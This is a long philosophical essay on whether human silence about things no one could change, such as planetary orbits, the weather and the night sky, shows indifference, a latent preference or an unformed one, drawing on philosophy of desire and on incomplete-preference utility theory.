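# Human preferences about things no one could ever change: planetary orbits, the weather and the night sky

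## What could silence about the sky, the weather and the planets mean?

People make most of their preferences known by choosing, buying, voting or complaining. They have left hardly any such record about things nobody could change, such as the Earth's distance from the Sun, the length of the year, the paths of the other planets, the stars visible at night and, with some complications, the weather. People knew about these things but couldn't control them, so they never had to decide how they should be. The lack of a record becomes a practical problem once a government, a company or an artificial system can change what ordinary people cannot.

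Suppose such an agent can shift a planet's orbit. It searches the archives for anyone who objected to the present orbits, asked for different ones, or asked for them to stay as they are, and finds almost nothing. Is it free to shift the orbit?

Moving a planet is consistent with known physics. *Astronomical engineering* (Korycansky, Laughlin and Adams, 2001) describes a way to widen the Earth's orbit. The Sun is slowly brightening, and in about a billion years it will do catastrophic damage to life on the surface. The method steers a large asteroid, or an icy body from the Kuiper Belt beyond Neptune, so that it passes just ahead of the Earth and gives it some orbital energy. The body then swings past Jupiter on its way out and regains what it lost. A body of 10²² grams transfers roughly 10³⁴ ergs per pass, and moving the Earth out to one and a half times its present distance from the Sun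 takes nearly 10⁴⁰, so about a million passes are needed, one every 6,000 years or so. The paper calls long-term planetary engineering "almost alarmingly feasible". *The Cosmic Hitchhikers Hypothesis* (2022) mentions another method, proposed by McInnes, which uses the pressure of sunlight on a huge reflective sail.

Korycansky and colleagues did not discuss whether anybody wants the Earth moved. They treated the survival of the biosphere as reason enough to move it, said that such schemes raise "important questions of responsibility", and referred the reader to Pollack and Sagan.

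One vocal exception in the archives is Alexander Abian, a mathematician at Iowa State University who campaigned until his death in 1999 for the destruction of the Moon because he thought this would give the Earth a better climate. Kook Science's *Alexander Abian* reproduces a 1998 newsgroup post in which he said he wanted to jolt the Earth into "a saner orbit". The replies that Futility Closet (2022) collected are almost all practical. One critic told him that removing the Moon would not change the Earth's tilt as he supposed, and that the energy required would destroy the Earth as well. A spokesman for the British Association for the Advancement of Science asked what would happen if the experiment went wrong. Only the Meteorological Office, which said a moonless Earth would be "bleak and tideless", came close to suggesting that people might like having a Moon.

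### Knowing about a thing and controlling it

People can be silent about something because they have never heard of it. Nobody in ancient Athens had a view on whether to use up Kuiper Belt objects for the sake of the biosphere, and we can't conclude anything from their silence.

People can also be silent about something they control. A household leaving its thermostat at 19 degrees all winter is decent evidence that the temperature suits them, since anyone in the house could have changed it.

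The orbit, the night sky and, for most of history, the weather fit neither description. People saw them and often understood them well, but no person or agent could deliberately change them. The thermostat inference therefore fails, because leaving the Earth's orbit alone was never a choice and so cannot show approval. Ignorance doesn't explain the silence either, since people had every chance to form a view about the length of winter.

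Whether they did form one depends partly on what a preference is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats it as a subjective comparison, in which someone ranks one thing against another. A desire needs only one object, such as a cup of tea. A disposition is a tendency to do or feel something in the right circumstances, as a glass is disposed to break even if nobody ever drops it. On the most widely held theory in the encyclopedia's *Desire* (2009), to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes would bring it about. On a rival theory, it is to be disposed to feel pleasure when the thing seems to be the case. On either theory, a desire that nothing has triggered leaves no trace in an archive. *Desire* gives the example of Ben, who wants new skates for two or three months but thinks about them only now and then. He has the desire the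 whole time, but a historian who observed him on a day when he wasn't thinking about skates would miss it.

### Three readings

So the agent has three ways to read what it found, and they license very different behaviour.

Silence might mean that people are indifferent, with a settled view that the present orbit and the altered one are exactly equal in value. If so, an agent able to change the orbit may choose either, and even a trivial saving in fuel is reason enough to decide.

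Silence might reflect a latent preference, one that people hold firmly but have had no occasion to express. In that case, the agent needs to find out what people prefer before acting, and it has no right to assume that they favour the current orbit. Some people may have hated long winters all their lives but never mentioned the Earth's tilt because no one could change it.

Alternatively, people might not have formed a preference yet, though they might later. In that case, there is no existing ranking for the agent to discover. Nobody has judged the two orbits equal or the change worse, so the agent has neither permission to make the change nor a prohibition against it. What it does next may well influence what people end up wanting.

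Preference logic distinguishes precisely between indifference, a latent preference and an unformed preference. An indifferent person holds that the present orbit is at least as good as an altered one, and that the altered one is at least as good as the present one. Someone with a latent preference holds one of these views and rejects the other, while someone with an unformed preference holds neither. Checking only for a favourite can't separate indifference from an unformed preference. Other tests can, but nobody can run them on an archive.

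Economists commonly assume completeness, the condition that a person either prefers one of any two options or ranks them as equal. Under that assumption an unformed preference is impossible, so an agent that adopts it may unintentionally rule out one of its three readings of silence before looking at any evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people often neither have nor need complete preferences. For example, a woman who knows which of five objects she likes best need not rank the other four. People had even less need to rank planetary orbits, because only one was available to them.

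The entry also sorts incomplete preferences, those that leave some pairs of options unranked, by what would happen if the person tried to fill the gap. Sometimes there is exactly one way to fill it, which the person will find by reflecting, and this is close to having a latent preference. Sometimes there are several ways to fill it and nothing yet determines which, and this is the clearest case of an unformed preference. Sometimes the gap cannot be filled at all, as when someone cannot say whether the loss of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda. People may therefore never make up their minds about the sky, however long an agent waits for them to do so.

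The encyclopedia also gives a simple rule for combining many people's preferences when none of them conflict. The group prefers an option if at least one member does and no member prefers the opposite. The result can depend heavily on how silence is interpreted, and someone using the rule might count missing rankings as indifference for convenience. Abian wanted the Moon gone, and if we leave aside the handful of people who wrote back to him, everyone else was silent. If their silence counts as indifference, the group prefers to get rid of the Moon. By the same reasoning, an agent with a vote and some mild wish of its own would be entitled to rearrange the planets. This is a bad result even though the rule was applied correctly, so the mistake lies in treating people who have never considered a question as if they had considered it and didn't mind.

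Nothing requires everyone to fit the same reading, of course. Eight billion people could easily include some of each.

### Caring about the orbit and caring about the seasons

If the Earth were moved today, before the Sun brightens, to one and a half times its present distance from the Sun, it would receive less than half the sunlight it gets now, and a year would last about 22 months. Farmers would soon have opinions about the Earth's orbit.

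But that opinion would be about harvests. Philosophers call a desire intrinsic when its holder wants the thing at least partly for its own sake, and instrumental when its holder wants it only as a means to something else. Nearly all the concern people would show about the Earth's orbit looks instrumental, and it poses no special difficulty for the agent. People have said they want to be warm and fed for as long as there are records, so their silence about orbital radius would not excuse an agent that froze them.

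The hard question is whether people care about a change apart from its effects, and the Korycansky scheme contains a good example. The energy for moving the Earth would come from Jupiter, whose orbit would shrink by about half of one per cent, making its year, nearly twelve of ours, about a month shorter. Korycansky and colleagues warn that this could destabilise some asteroids, but if the agent dealt with those, no tide or harvest on Earth would change. Would anyone still mind that Jupiter's orbit had changed?

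Many people will say they don't mind whether Jupiter is moved. Others may feel a slight reluctance that they can't explain, and dismissing it would be rash, because a preference about Jupiter could follow from something they already care about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes such preferences as "realizer desires". Someone who wants for its own sake to be tolerant will want not to yell at a drunk in the street, because holding back is an instance of tolerance, not a cause of it. Similarly, someone who wants for its own sake that people leave wild things alone has a reason to want Jupiter left where it is, even if they have never thought about Jupiter. They only have to make the connection. Such a person may say nothing about Jupiter and still have a firm view about wild things in general.

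The Moon is a harder case. It raises tides and may also keep the Earth's tilt steady, which is one reason Korycansky and colleagues worried that their scheme would probably strip it away unless some of the passes moved it along too. An agent could in principle replace those effects, but it would still have removed something that people look at. If the pleasure of looking counts as another effect, almost nothing remains of the preference once effects are set aside, whereas a large part remains if that pleasure belongs to caring about the Moon itself. The word "bleak" could fit either interpretation.

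### Where people did speak up

People have not been completely silent about the sky, the weather and the planets. They prayed for rain long before anyone tried to seed a cloud, and they read their fortunes in the planets. They complain about the weather every day. Since 1945, members of the American public and some scientists have proposed dropping nuclear bombs on hurricanes, although a bomb releases too little energy to have much effect on one.

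Most of this fits the distinction between a thing and its effects. People who prayed for rain wanted crops. They also believed they were addressing someone who could bring rain, even though no human could, which suggests that people state preferences about nature when they think somebody can act on them. Astrologers mostly wanted to know what Jupiter's position foretold and did not ask for Jupiter to be somewhere else.

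Apart from the question of control, weather also differs from orbits in that people experience it varying. A preference requires a comparison, and anyone who has lived through a wet summer and a dry one can compare them, but nobody has lived with a different planetary orbit. People are therefore rather more likely to have formed no preference about the planets than about rain, so an agent should not interpret all of their silence in the same way.

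### Jonas on power and responsibility

The philosopher Hans Jonas argued that nature attracted little moral comment in the past because people could do it no lasting harm. He made the argument in an essay, *Technology and Responsibility* (1973), and at book length in *The Imperative of Responsibility*. He begins with a chorus from Sophocles' *Antigone* that praises man for ploughing the earth, netting fish, crossing winter seas and finding refuge from the rain. The chorus is in awe of human cleverness but assumes that the earth and the sea will stay the same. In Jonas's view, dealings with the non-human world were therefore "ethically neutral", and right and wrong concerned how people treated one another, at close range and within a lifetime or so.

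Modern technology ended that. The damage already done showed that nature was vulnerable, and people became responsible for the whole biosphere because they now had power over it. Jonas added that people's power to act exceeds their ability to predict the results, so admitting ignorance becomes a duty in its own right.

His history is sweeping given its evidence, which is mainly one Greek chorus, some familiar maxims and a little Kant and Aristotle. It also concerns duties, whereas the agent with the planet wants to know about preferences. But his explanation applies fairly well to preferences too. People didn't have to take a position on things nobody could change, so their silence is poor evidence that they were indifferent.

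The new responsibility gives reasons both for and against changing the Earth's orbit. Jonas held that the continued existence of mankind comes first, which is a reason to move the Earth before the Sun ruins it. He also wanted bad forecasts to take priority over good ones, a rule that Franzini Tibaldeo (2015), in *The Heuristics of Fear*, connects with the stakes involved. The scheme would send a body perhaps 100 kilometres across past the Earth about a million times, at a height of some 3,600 kilometres, and a single collision would sterilise the planet down to the level of bacteria. Since there is most of a billion years left to act, Jonas's rule seems to favour waiting.

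One obvious objection is that power over a thing only reveals a value it already had. The sea was worth protecting before anyone could poison it. Jonas would have agreed with much of this. Young, in *Hans Jonas*, reads him as basing responsibility on objective fact, on a tendency in nature towards conscious life that is good in itself. Franzini Tibaldeo says that the value of a goal does not depend on me, but my power over it makes it my concern. If that is right, an agent could not clear itself of responsibility even by proving that everyone was indifferent, because that value does not depend on anyone's preference.

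The same objection can be made about preferences, where it is harder to settle. Jonas thought that people learn what they cherish by fearing for it, which suggests that the attachment came first and the threat only revealed it. But suppose a woman who has never thought much about the Moon is dismayed to hear that it will be removed. She may have been attached to it all her life, or the news may have created the attachment. People objected when satellites began to crowd the night sky, but objections made after a change fit either explanation. If the woman was already attached to the Moon, an agent that removed it while she was silent acted against what she wanted. If the news created the attachment, the agent violated no preference she had at the time, but caused her to mind from then on.

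## Can people want what they could never bring about?

If people could only want what they had some chance of bringing about, nobody would have had a preference about orbits, which would explain why nobody recorded one.

Aristotle argued in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that people can wish for things they could never bring about, but cannot choose them. They can wish for impossible things, such as immortality, and for things their own efforts cannot affect, such as a particular athlete's victory. But people choose only what they think they can bring about, so someone who claimed to have chosen immortality would sound silly. Deliberation has the same limit. Nobody deliberates about the solstices, the risings of the stars, or droughts and rains, and no Spartan deliberates about the best constitution for the Scythians.

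Aristotle described deliberation as starting from an end and working back through the means until it reaches something the person can do. A person who comes to an impossible step stops deliberating. A farmer who wished for an earlier spring would stop almost at once, without planning or attempting anything, but would still wish for it as strongly as ever.

Wishes can leave records even when no one can act on them, though. For thousands of years, people have written about wanting to live for ever. If many people had longed for a different orbit, some of them would probably have written about that too, so the lack of such records is mild evidence against a strong and widespread wish for change. It is hardly evidence against a wish for things to stay as they are, since people have little reason to mention wanting what they already have.

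Aristotle also counted what our friends can do among the things that are possible for us, because we still initiate the action. So we could sensibly deliberate about the solstices as soon as a powerful agent could change them at our request.

### Creatures that can only watch

The most widely held theory of desire, the action-based theory, ties desire to a disposition to act, so it accounts less easily for hopeless wishes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the desire never to have been born as a difficult case for the theory, since a person with that desire has nothing sensible to be disposed to do.

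The philosopher Galen Strawson attacked the theory in *Mental Reality* (1994) with an invented species, the Weather Watchers, who are rooted to the ground and "profoundly interested in the local weather". They have thoughts, emotions and beliefs, but they cannot move, speak or even deliberately call an image to mind, and they do not believe they can influence the weather. Strawson held that they still want it to be one way or another, although they are not disposed to behave in any way at all. If so, wanting something is not the same as being disposed to act. According to the encyclopedia, actual people with certain neurological injuries might be in a similar position. Strawson's own view ties wanting to pleasure and displeasure. In *Wanting and Affect*, Roughley agrees that the story defeats the action-based theory but complains that Strawson barely argues for his alternative.

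Michael Smith, who has set out the action-based theory in several works, replied to Strawson in *Galen Strawson and the Weather Watchers* (1998). One might object to Strawson that the Weather Watchers would act if they could. Strawson answered that this makes them disposed to form dispositions to act, which is different from already having those dispositions. According to Tony Milligan's *Whimsical Desires* (2007), Smith regarded the difference as a quibble.

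The conditions attached to a disposition sometimes matter. Milligan supposes that he is disposed to applaud at the end of *Tristan and Isolde*. A heap of the chemicals that make up his body would applaud too if somebody first organised it into him, but it seems wrong to say that the heap likes Wagner. Strawson therefore required that the conditions that trigger a thing's disposition not include turning that thing into an agent. Under this rule, the Weather Watchers seem to have no dispositions to act, because they would first have to become agents.

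Smith's side has a better defence. Sabine Döring and Bahadir Eker, in a chapter of Lauria and Deonna's *The Nature of Desire* (2017), imagine Wendy, a Weather Watcher who longs for snow and dislikes rain. Suppose, impossibly, that she could call up images at will and believed that picturing a snow shower would help to cause one. She would picture snow. If she believed the same about rain, she would not picture rain. Both claims are plainly true of her, even though neither situation can ever arise, and the difference between them has to come from something in Wendy's mind now. The heap of chemicals has no mind, so Döring and Eker can grant Wendy a disposition that will never show itself without granting one to the heap.

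We know how Wendy would act only because we were first told what she longs for, which suggests that the wanting is basic and the disposition follows from it. A defender of the theory can answer that a glass is fragile even though its structure explains why it would break, and that wanting works the same way. But we can advise a powerful agent without settling this. All parties agree that Wendy strongly favours snow, and an agent that gained control of her weather would be wrong to infer from her silence that rain would do just as well.

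People's silence is a little more informative than Wendy's, because people could have spoken. But the Weather Watchers show that someone can have a strong preference without leaving any record of it.

Oddly, Döring and Eker go on to deny that Wendy desires snow. In their view, someone who is certain that nothing they could possibly do would contribute to something can only wish for it, as we might wish that Mozart had lived into his late seventies. Someone who is unsure can still desire it. They also hold that people can't desire what they think is already the case, though people can desire that it continue.

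The blog post *On Desire 2018. Part 19* (2018) objects that desires would then vanish and reappear for no good reason. Someone might work to bring a thing about, get it, stop, lose it and start again. It would be strange if the desire had ceased to exist in the meantime, as strange as a magnetic field ceasing to exist while the only compass was broken. The objection concerns things people already have, but it applies about as well to things they believe to be out of reach. On the view it criticizes, if people became able to change something about Venus, millions might acquire a desire about it without feeling any differently about the planet.

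Döring and Eker have an answer. On their account, a wish already involves the same inclination to act as a desire, so Tuesday's news would turn the wish into a desire without changing the underlying attitude. That is a fair answer, but it makes the distinction between wishes and desires a poor guide to what an agent may do. An agent that moved Venus on Monday because people had only wishes about it would be exploiting the definition, since their underlying attitude would be the same on Tuesday.

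### Grief, sunshine and a friend's theory

Milligan agrees with Strawson but uses ordinary people as his examples. They may want to fly like a bird, or want the past to have been different, the sun to shine on a remote future date, or something to happen on another planet. He calls these helpless desires, because the people who have them can do nothing to fulfil them. A sceptic will say that most of them are idle remarks about what would be fun, not desires.

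A helpless desire, one the person can do nothing to fulfil, can still be serious. The bereaved want the dead person back, and nobody would call that whimsical. For Milligan, a helpless desire is whimsical if the person sees no intrinsic value in the matter and also doesn't consider it part of what they need for life to go well. A farmer's desire for rain was helpless for most of history but never whimsical, because the farm depended on rain. Wanting the sun to shine on one particular afternoon a thousand years from now is usually both helpless and whimsical. Wanting Venus to stay where it is could be whimsical in some people, but not in someone who thinks there is value in leaving wild things alone and sees that Venus is one of them.

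Grief is nevertheless a poor example of a desire without a disposition to act, since grieving people do many things, even if none is meant to bring the person back. Whimsical desires suit Milligan's argument better, if they are real desires. He defends them with what he calls the desirability condition: people can desire, in the full sense, any intelligible state of affairs.

His argument for this is a story about two friends. Mr X has written a paper arguing that Torter, a strange substance on a distant planet, is H₂O. Mr Y wants the paper to succeed by being right, not merely by being clever. Once Y reads it and understands what would make it right, he must also want Torter to be H₂O if he really wants X to be right. He may have no interest in the chemistry of distant planets, but his desire has a "borrowed seriousness" that comes from his concern for his friend. He need not be disposed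 to do anything about it, not even to gaze at the night sky in frustration, because the chemistry itself doesn't bother him.

Y's desire would disappear if X changed his mind, but that need not make it flimsy, since many solid desires depend on something else in this way. A traveller who stops wanting a train ticket when her trip falls through did want it until then.

The argument's weakness is that little follows from it about actual people. If Milligan is right, people could have wanted the planets to stay put, or to move, at a time when no one could affect them. So an agent cannot dismiss the possibility of a latent preference on the grounds that the planets were out of reach. But the desirability condition only concerns what people can desire, and gives no reason to think that any particular person had such a desire. Borrowed seriousness might make these desires more common than they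 look. If an astronomer loves Venus, her father may want it left alone for her sake, even though he couldn't find it in the sky.

### Being disposed to become disposed

An agent that searches the archives and finds no objections to moving Venus might still predict that people would object if they believed they could stop it. Would that mean they are already disposed to object?

Strawson's limit does not help here because people are already agents, so Milligan adds another. The conditions that trigger a disposition cannot include a change in the person's beliefs about which outcomes are desirable or which acts would bring about a desired outcome. Coming to believe that one could stop the move is a change of the second kind. So the agent's prediction, however accurate, shows only that people are disposed to form a disposition to object.

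Milligan supports his limit with the example of Gandhi. If Gandhi had come to believe that serial murder was desirable and that he had the opportunity to commit it, he would presumably have tried. It would be absurd to conclude that he had a murderous disposition only slightly different from Jack the Ripper's. The conditional instead describes how Gandhi would have had to change before he acquired such a disposition.

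That is convincing about changes in what a person finds desirable. Milligan says that similar considerations apply to beliefs about means, but the two kinds of change look rather different. A thirsty man who learns that the well is to the north and sets off towards it has not changed in character. By Milligan's limit, he had no disposition to walk north until he heard about the well, only a disposition to form one. Milligan can accept this, since he thinks the man can want water without being disposed to do anything. But it is awkward for anyone who hopes to infer what people want from what they are disposed to do, because so many useful predictions involve people finding out how to get something.

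The limit is still worth having, because the agent's prediction could be true of two very different people. One man has loved Venus, the evening star, all his life and would be wretched without it, but it has never occurred to him that anyone could alter it. He would object as soon as he learned that an objection would work. His neighbour has no feelings about Venus, but the same news would start her thinking, and she would decide that planets ought to be left alone. Both would sign the same petition, but his preference is latent and hers is unformed.

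Milligan defends the distinction between having a disposition and being disposed to form one by pointing to its use in ethics. A person with a vicious disposition is corrupt, while a person who is merely disposed to acquire one is at worst weak. As in the case of the woman and the Moon, the distinction matters to the agent because only the man already has a preference to override.

### Stored preferences and preferences waiting to form

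In 1994, the philosopher Robert Audi drew a parallel distinction between dispositional beliefs, which a person already has but isn't thinking about, and dispositions to believe, which are a readiness to form beliefs the person doesn't yet have.

Rose and Schaffer (2012), in *Knowledge Entails Dispositional Belief*, discuss Kate, who has memorised the year of Queen Elizabeth's death for a history test. Before she can recall it, the teacher announces that one minute is left, and she panics. The year is still in her memory, so it is natural to say that she believes it dispositionally. Suppose Kate has never considered whether the year is divisible by seven. She could work it out, and would then believe the answer, but it would be odd to say that she had believed it all along.

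The distinction, when applied to desires, fits two of the agent's interpretations of silence fairly well. A latent preference is like the date in Kate's memory, and an unformed one is like the sum she hasn't done.

Even with beliefs, it is hard to separate the ones a person already has from the ones they are about to form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on belief notes that anyone who knows there are eight planets seems also to believe that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end. Nobody stores all of these beliefs separately. One proposal is that people implicitly believe whatever they could swiftly derive from their explicit beliefs, but swiftness is a matter of degree, so the line is not sharp.

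Some preferences about Venus would pass a test of swiftness. A woman who firmly wants wild things left alone needs about a second to work out what she thinks of moving a planet, and it would be pedantic to insist that she had no preference until then. But suppose she also wants humanity to have a second home, and moving Venus away from the Sun might help to provide one. She can no longer decide quickly, and her answer could depend on which consideration occurs to her first. Unlike Kate's sum, her problem may have no right answer, and if her preferences are incomplete it may never have one. Her idealised preference is what she would conclude with full information and a long time to reflect, and she need not hold it now.

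Audi's distinction also applies to desires, though with more borderline cases. An agent can be reasonably confident that a person has a latent preference when it follows quickly from something the person already cares about and conflicts with nothing else they care about.

### The postman and Venus

A postman might see Venus on some clear evenings for forty years and never wonder whether it should stay where it is. If a powerful agent could now move it, the only change on Earth would be that he would no longer see it. What he wants, if anything, depends on which theory of desire is right.

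On the action-based theory, his preference depends on what he is disposed to do. It could be latent, if feelings he already has would lead him to sign a petition as soon as he heard the news, or unformed, if he would have to make up his mind first. A signature alone would not show which, and it might not reflect a desire at all, since he might sign every petition he sees. Döring and Eker discuss Warren Quinn's example of a man who turns on every radio he comes across, with no wish to hear anything. Quinn doubted that such a bare urge could make sense of what the man does. A signature given by reflex would likewise be poor evidence that the signer cares about Venus.

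Under Döring and Eker's requirement for desire, an astronomer who is certain that nothing she could do would affect Venus cannot desire that it stay where it is. She can only wish it. The postman has never considered whether he could affect Venus, so he isn't certain that he can't, and he can still have the desire. This would not hold if he implicitly believes that postmen can't move planets, in the same way that he believes there are fewer than eleven planets. Either way, both of them can have a wish about Venus that they have never expressed, and a wish is enough for a latent preference.

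Strawson's view makes it easier to count as having a latent preference. If the postman would be sad to look up and find Venus gone, then he wants it there, even if he has never thought about it. The lack of any record of such a preference is therefore very weak evidence that people don't have it. This standard may be too loose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some philosophers take pleasure to be an effect of satisfied desire, and an effect can have other causes. The postman might be upset simply because something familiar had vanished without warning.

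Other philosophers connect desire with goodness. If desiring something means believing it is good, the postman has no desire about Venus's orbit unless such a belief follows quickly from others he holds. Dennis Stampe and Graham Oddie have proposed that desiring something means that it appears good, as a face may look familiar before one has judged whose it is. Venus has looked lovely to the postman many times, but it was seeing the planet that appeared good to him, and its orbit has never appeared to him in any way. On either version, the natural reading is that someone who hasn't connected Venus with anything they already think good has not yet formed a preference about its orbit.

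Two further theories in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggest the same conclusion. T. M. Scanlon describes a kind of desire in which a person keeps thinking of something favourably and noticing reasons for it. This hasn't happened to the postman, though he may be disposed to notice such reasons once the subject comes up. Timothy Schroeder identifies desires with the mechanisms behind a form of unconscious learning from reward. On his theory, a creature that could neither move nor feel might still have desires if it could represent things and learn in the right way, so a Weather Watcher might have them. The postman's lack of power over Venus would not prevent him from wanting it to stay where it is, but he would need some mental representation of its staying there, and he may never have had one.

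These considerations give the least support to the view that the postman is indifferent. He might implicitly rank Venus where it is and Venus somewhere else as exactly equal if he already thought that nothing beyond the Earth mattered. But merely having no desire about Venus either way doesn't amount to ranking the two equally, because he has never compared them. This is a problem for the argument that, if preferring one thing to another is just desiring it more strongly, he must be indifferent because his desire for each has a strength of zero.

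## How can indifference be told apart from having no preference yet?

When a person is asked which of two skies they would prefer, "neither" can mean that they rank the two as exactly equal or that they haven't ranked them. Economists and philosophers have devised tests to tell these apart. The tests start from weak preference, written A ≽ B, which means that a person regards A as at least as good as B. Someone who accepts A ≽ B but not B ≽ A strictly prefers A. Someone who accepts both is indifferent, and for someone who accepts neither, the pair is unranked, or incomparable.

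The completeness axiom rules out unranked pairs. This is a demanding requirement because the standard theory of utility, which von Neumann and Morgenstern set out in 1944, applies the axiom to lotteries as well as to certain outcomes. Somebody with complete preferences can rank a 3 per cent chance of losing the Moon against a 40 per cent chance of losing Venus. Transitivity is much less demanding, since it requires only that the rankings a person does have be consistent, so that A ≽ B and B ≽ C together imply A ≽ C.

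In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962), the mathematician Robert Aumann called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms. Like the others, it describes real people inaccurately, but he found this one hard to accept even as a standard of rationality. A person who had to rank "highly hypothetical situations, which he will never face in real life" might feel unable to reach an honest decision. Other decisions might be too complicated. A person might also be willing to say only roughly what they like. For example, they might prefer a cup of cocoa to a gamble with a 75 per cent chance of coffee and a 25 per cent chance of tea, and prefer the gamble if those chances were reversed, but not be willing to name the exact odds at which they would switch.

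Planetary orbits fit Aumann's description of a hypothetical situation about as well as anything could. If he was right, people can be rational without ever ranking them, so an agent can't infer from people's rationality that those who expressed no view were indifferent.

### The fifty-dollar test

In 1986 the philosopher Joseph Raz imagined someone choosing between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. If they were equal, a slightly improved legal career would have to be better than the musical one, but Raz thought it was not. Ruth Chang later named this the small-improvement argument and gave it a general form. A version about preferences is older. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, Leonard Savage hinted at it in 1954, and Duncan Luce presented one in 1958 that he credited to Howard Raiffa.

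The argument depends on transitivity. If a person is indifferent between A and B, and prefers A with a small bonus to A alone, they must also prefer A with the bonus to B. So if they have no preference between A and B, and adding the bonus doesn't make them prefer A, they were not indifferent and the pair is unranked.

Suppose a powerful agent could brighten the night sky over the town where Nadia lives. She loves looking at the stars, and she also walks home late from work. For stargazing, she scores the present sky 10 and a brighter one 4. For walking home, she scores them 5 and 9. Each $50 she receives adds 1 to both scores. She regards one outcome as at least as good as another only if it scores at least as high on both.

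| Outcome | Stargazing score | Walking score |
|---|---|---|
| Present sky | 10 | 5 |
| Brighter sky | 4 | 9 |
| Brighter sky and $50 | 5 | 10 |
| Brighter sky and $300 | 10 | 15 |
| Brighter sky and $350 | 11 | 16 |

Without any money, the present sky scores higher on stargazing and the brighter sky scores higher on walking, so Nadia ranks neither above the other. Adding $50 to the brighter sky doesn't change this, because it still scores lower on stargazing, 5 to 10. If she were indifferent, adding one dollar would make her prefer the brighter sky.

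The brighter sky scores 6 points lower on stargazing, and it takes $300 to make up the difference. With more than $300 added, it scores higher on both stargazing and walking, and Nadia prefers it. (At exactly $300 it ties on stargazing and scores higher on walking, which counts as a strict preference under the definition above.) If the money came with the present sky instead, it would take $200 to make up that sky's 4-point deficit on walking. Nadia therefore has no single price at which the two skies balance. She can't say which she prefers anywhere in the range between $200 added to the present sky and $300 added to the brighter one.

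The test is worth running in both directions, because a man who slightly prefers the present sky, but hasn't admitted it, may also be unmoved by $50 attached to the brighter one. If the $50 is attached to the present sky instead, he will choose it at once. Nadia still can't choose, because the present sky now scores 11 and 6 against the brighter sky's 4 and 9.

### When the bonus fails for other reasons

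A bonus can be too small to notice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a row of a thousand cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so a drinker may be indifferent between each cup and the next, yet prefer the unsweetened cup at one end to the sweetest at the other. If indifference can fail to be transitive in this way, the small-improvement argument relies on a false assumption.

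Making the bonus noticeable only partly solves the problem. Suppose a man has a single score for everything and notices only differences greater than 1. He scores the present sky 5 and the brighter sky 5.5, so he can't tell them apart. A bonus of 1.2 raises the present sky to 6.2. He notices that this beats 5, but not that it beats 5.5, so the test finds the skies unranked even though his scores rank them. In *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice*, Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022) deal with such cases by counting two options as indifferent only if the difference between them is unnoticeable and they compare in the same way with every third option. The man's two skies fail this stricter definition because he can tell the improved sky from one of them but not the other. He would easily choose the improved sky over either if the bonus were much larger, so it makes sense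 to try several amounts.

Money may also be the wrong bonus, because somebody who thinks it disgraceful to sell the sky will ignore $50 for that reason alone. But the argument works with anything the person considers an improvement, such as a promise to switch off the extra brightness during meteor showers.

Ignorance is a more serious problem for the agent. Some philosophers reply to Raz that the two careers can be ranked, but we don't know enough to rank them. Similarly, a person's attitudes may already favour one sky before the person has worked that out. Such a person may be as unmoved by $50 as Nadia is. The test can show that a person isn't indifferent, but not whether further reflection would uncover an existing preference or create a new one.

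John Broome and others think that vagueness explains the cases better. Some people are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs won't settle it. Similarly, it may be neither true nor false that one career is at least as good as the other. Broome's own argument depends on a principle to which several philosophers have found counterexamples, but his view is attractive because it uses only vagueness, which everyone already accepts. If Nadia's case is like this, the agent still can't assume that she ranks the skies equally, because it isn't true that she does.

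Nadia can be unmoved by the bonus without being irrational. In *Small amendment arguments*, van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) identify exactly which conditions of rationality such arguments need to reveal incompleteness. They conclude that the arguments need not reveal any problem for rational choice, and arguably do so only if the person's ranking is complete. This makes sense, because someone who ranked the two skies as equal would contradict herself if adding a welcome bonus to one didn't make her prefer it.

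### On a par

In *The possibility of parity* (2002), Chang drew a different conclusion from the small-improvement argument. The argument shows that neither option is better and that they aren't equal. If better, worse and equal were the only ways two things could compare, it would follow that the options can't be compared. Chang proposed a fourth way, which she called being "on a par".

Chang's example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative, and their work is too different for them to be exactly equal. She asks us to imagine a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, running from Michelangelo down to someone clearly less creative than Mozart and therefore comparable with him. Chang thinks a small change in one respect can't make a comparable pair incomparable, so Mozart must be comparable with every sculptor in the series, including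 Michelangelo. Critics dispute this, and the coffee cups are a reason for caution about any argument that moves from one end of a series to the other by small steps.

Parity matters to the agent because somebody who judges two skies to be on a par has already compared them, unlike somebody who has never thought about the question. Neither will be swayed by $50, and for both, neither A ≽ B nor B ≽ A holds, so the agent can't tell them apart from that one pair. The agent would have to find out whether the person has reached a judgement.

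Parity is also a relation between values, and a person's preferences need not match it. Wlodek Rabinowicz defines two things as on a par when it is rationally permissible to prefer either one. On his account, the dark sky and the bright sky could be on a par even if Nadia's neighbour firmly prefers the dark one, and the neighbour would not be mistaken. An agent that established parity would still have to ask what each person wanted.

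### Several scores in one person

Nadia's table illustrates a general method. In 1944 von Neumann and Morgenstern conceded that a person might not always be able to decide which of two things they prefer. They said that a theory was possible without completeness, the assumption that people can always compare two options, and that utility would then be something like a list of numbers instead of a single number, but they didn't develop it. Aumann wrote in 1962 that it wasn't clear to him how this could work.

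Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected Utility Without the Completeness Axiom*, supplied the details. They represent a person by a set U of utility functions, each of which scores every possible outcome. For any two lotteries p and q, the person weakly prefers p exactly when every function in the set gives it at least as high an expected score:

p ≽ q if and only if E_p(u) ≥ E_q(u) for every u in U.

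The person has a preference if all the functions agree, but the pair is unranked if two of them disagree, as Nadia's do about the skies. If the set contains only one function, the result is the ordinary theory, in which every pair is ranked.

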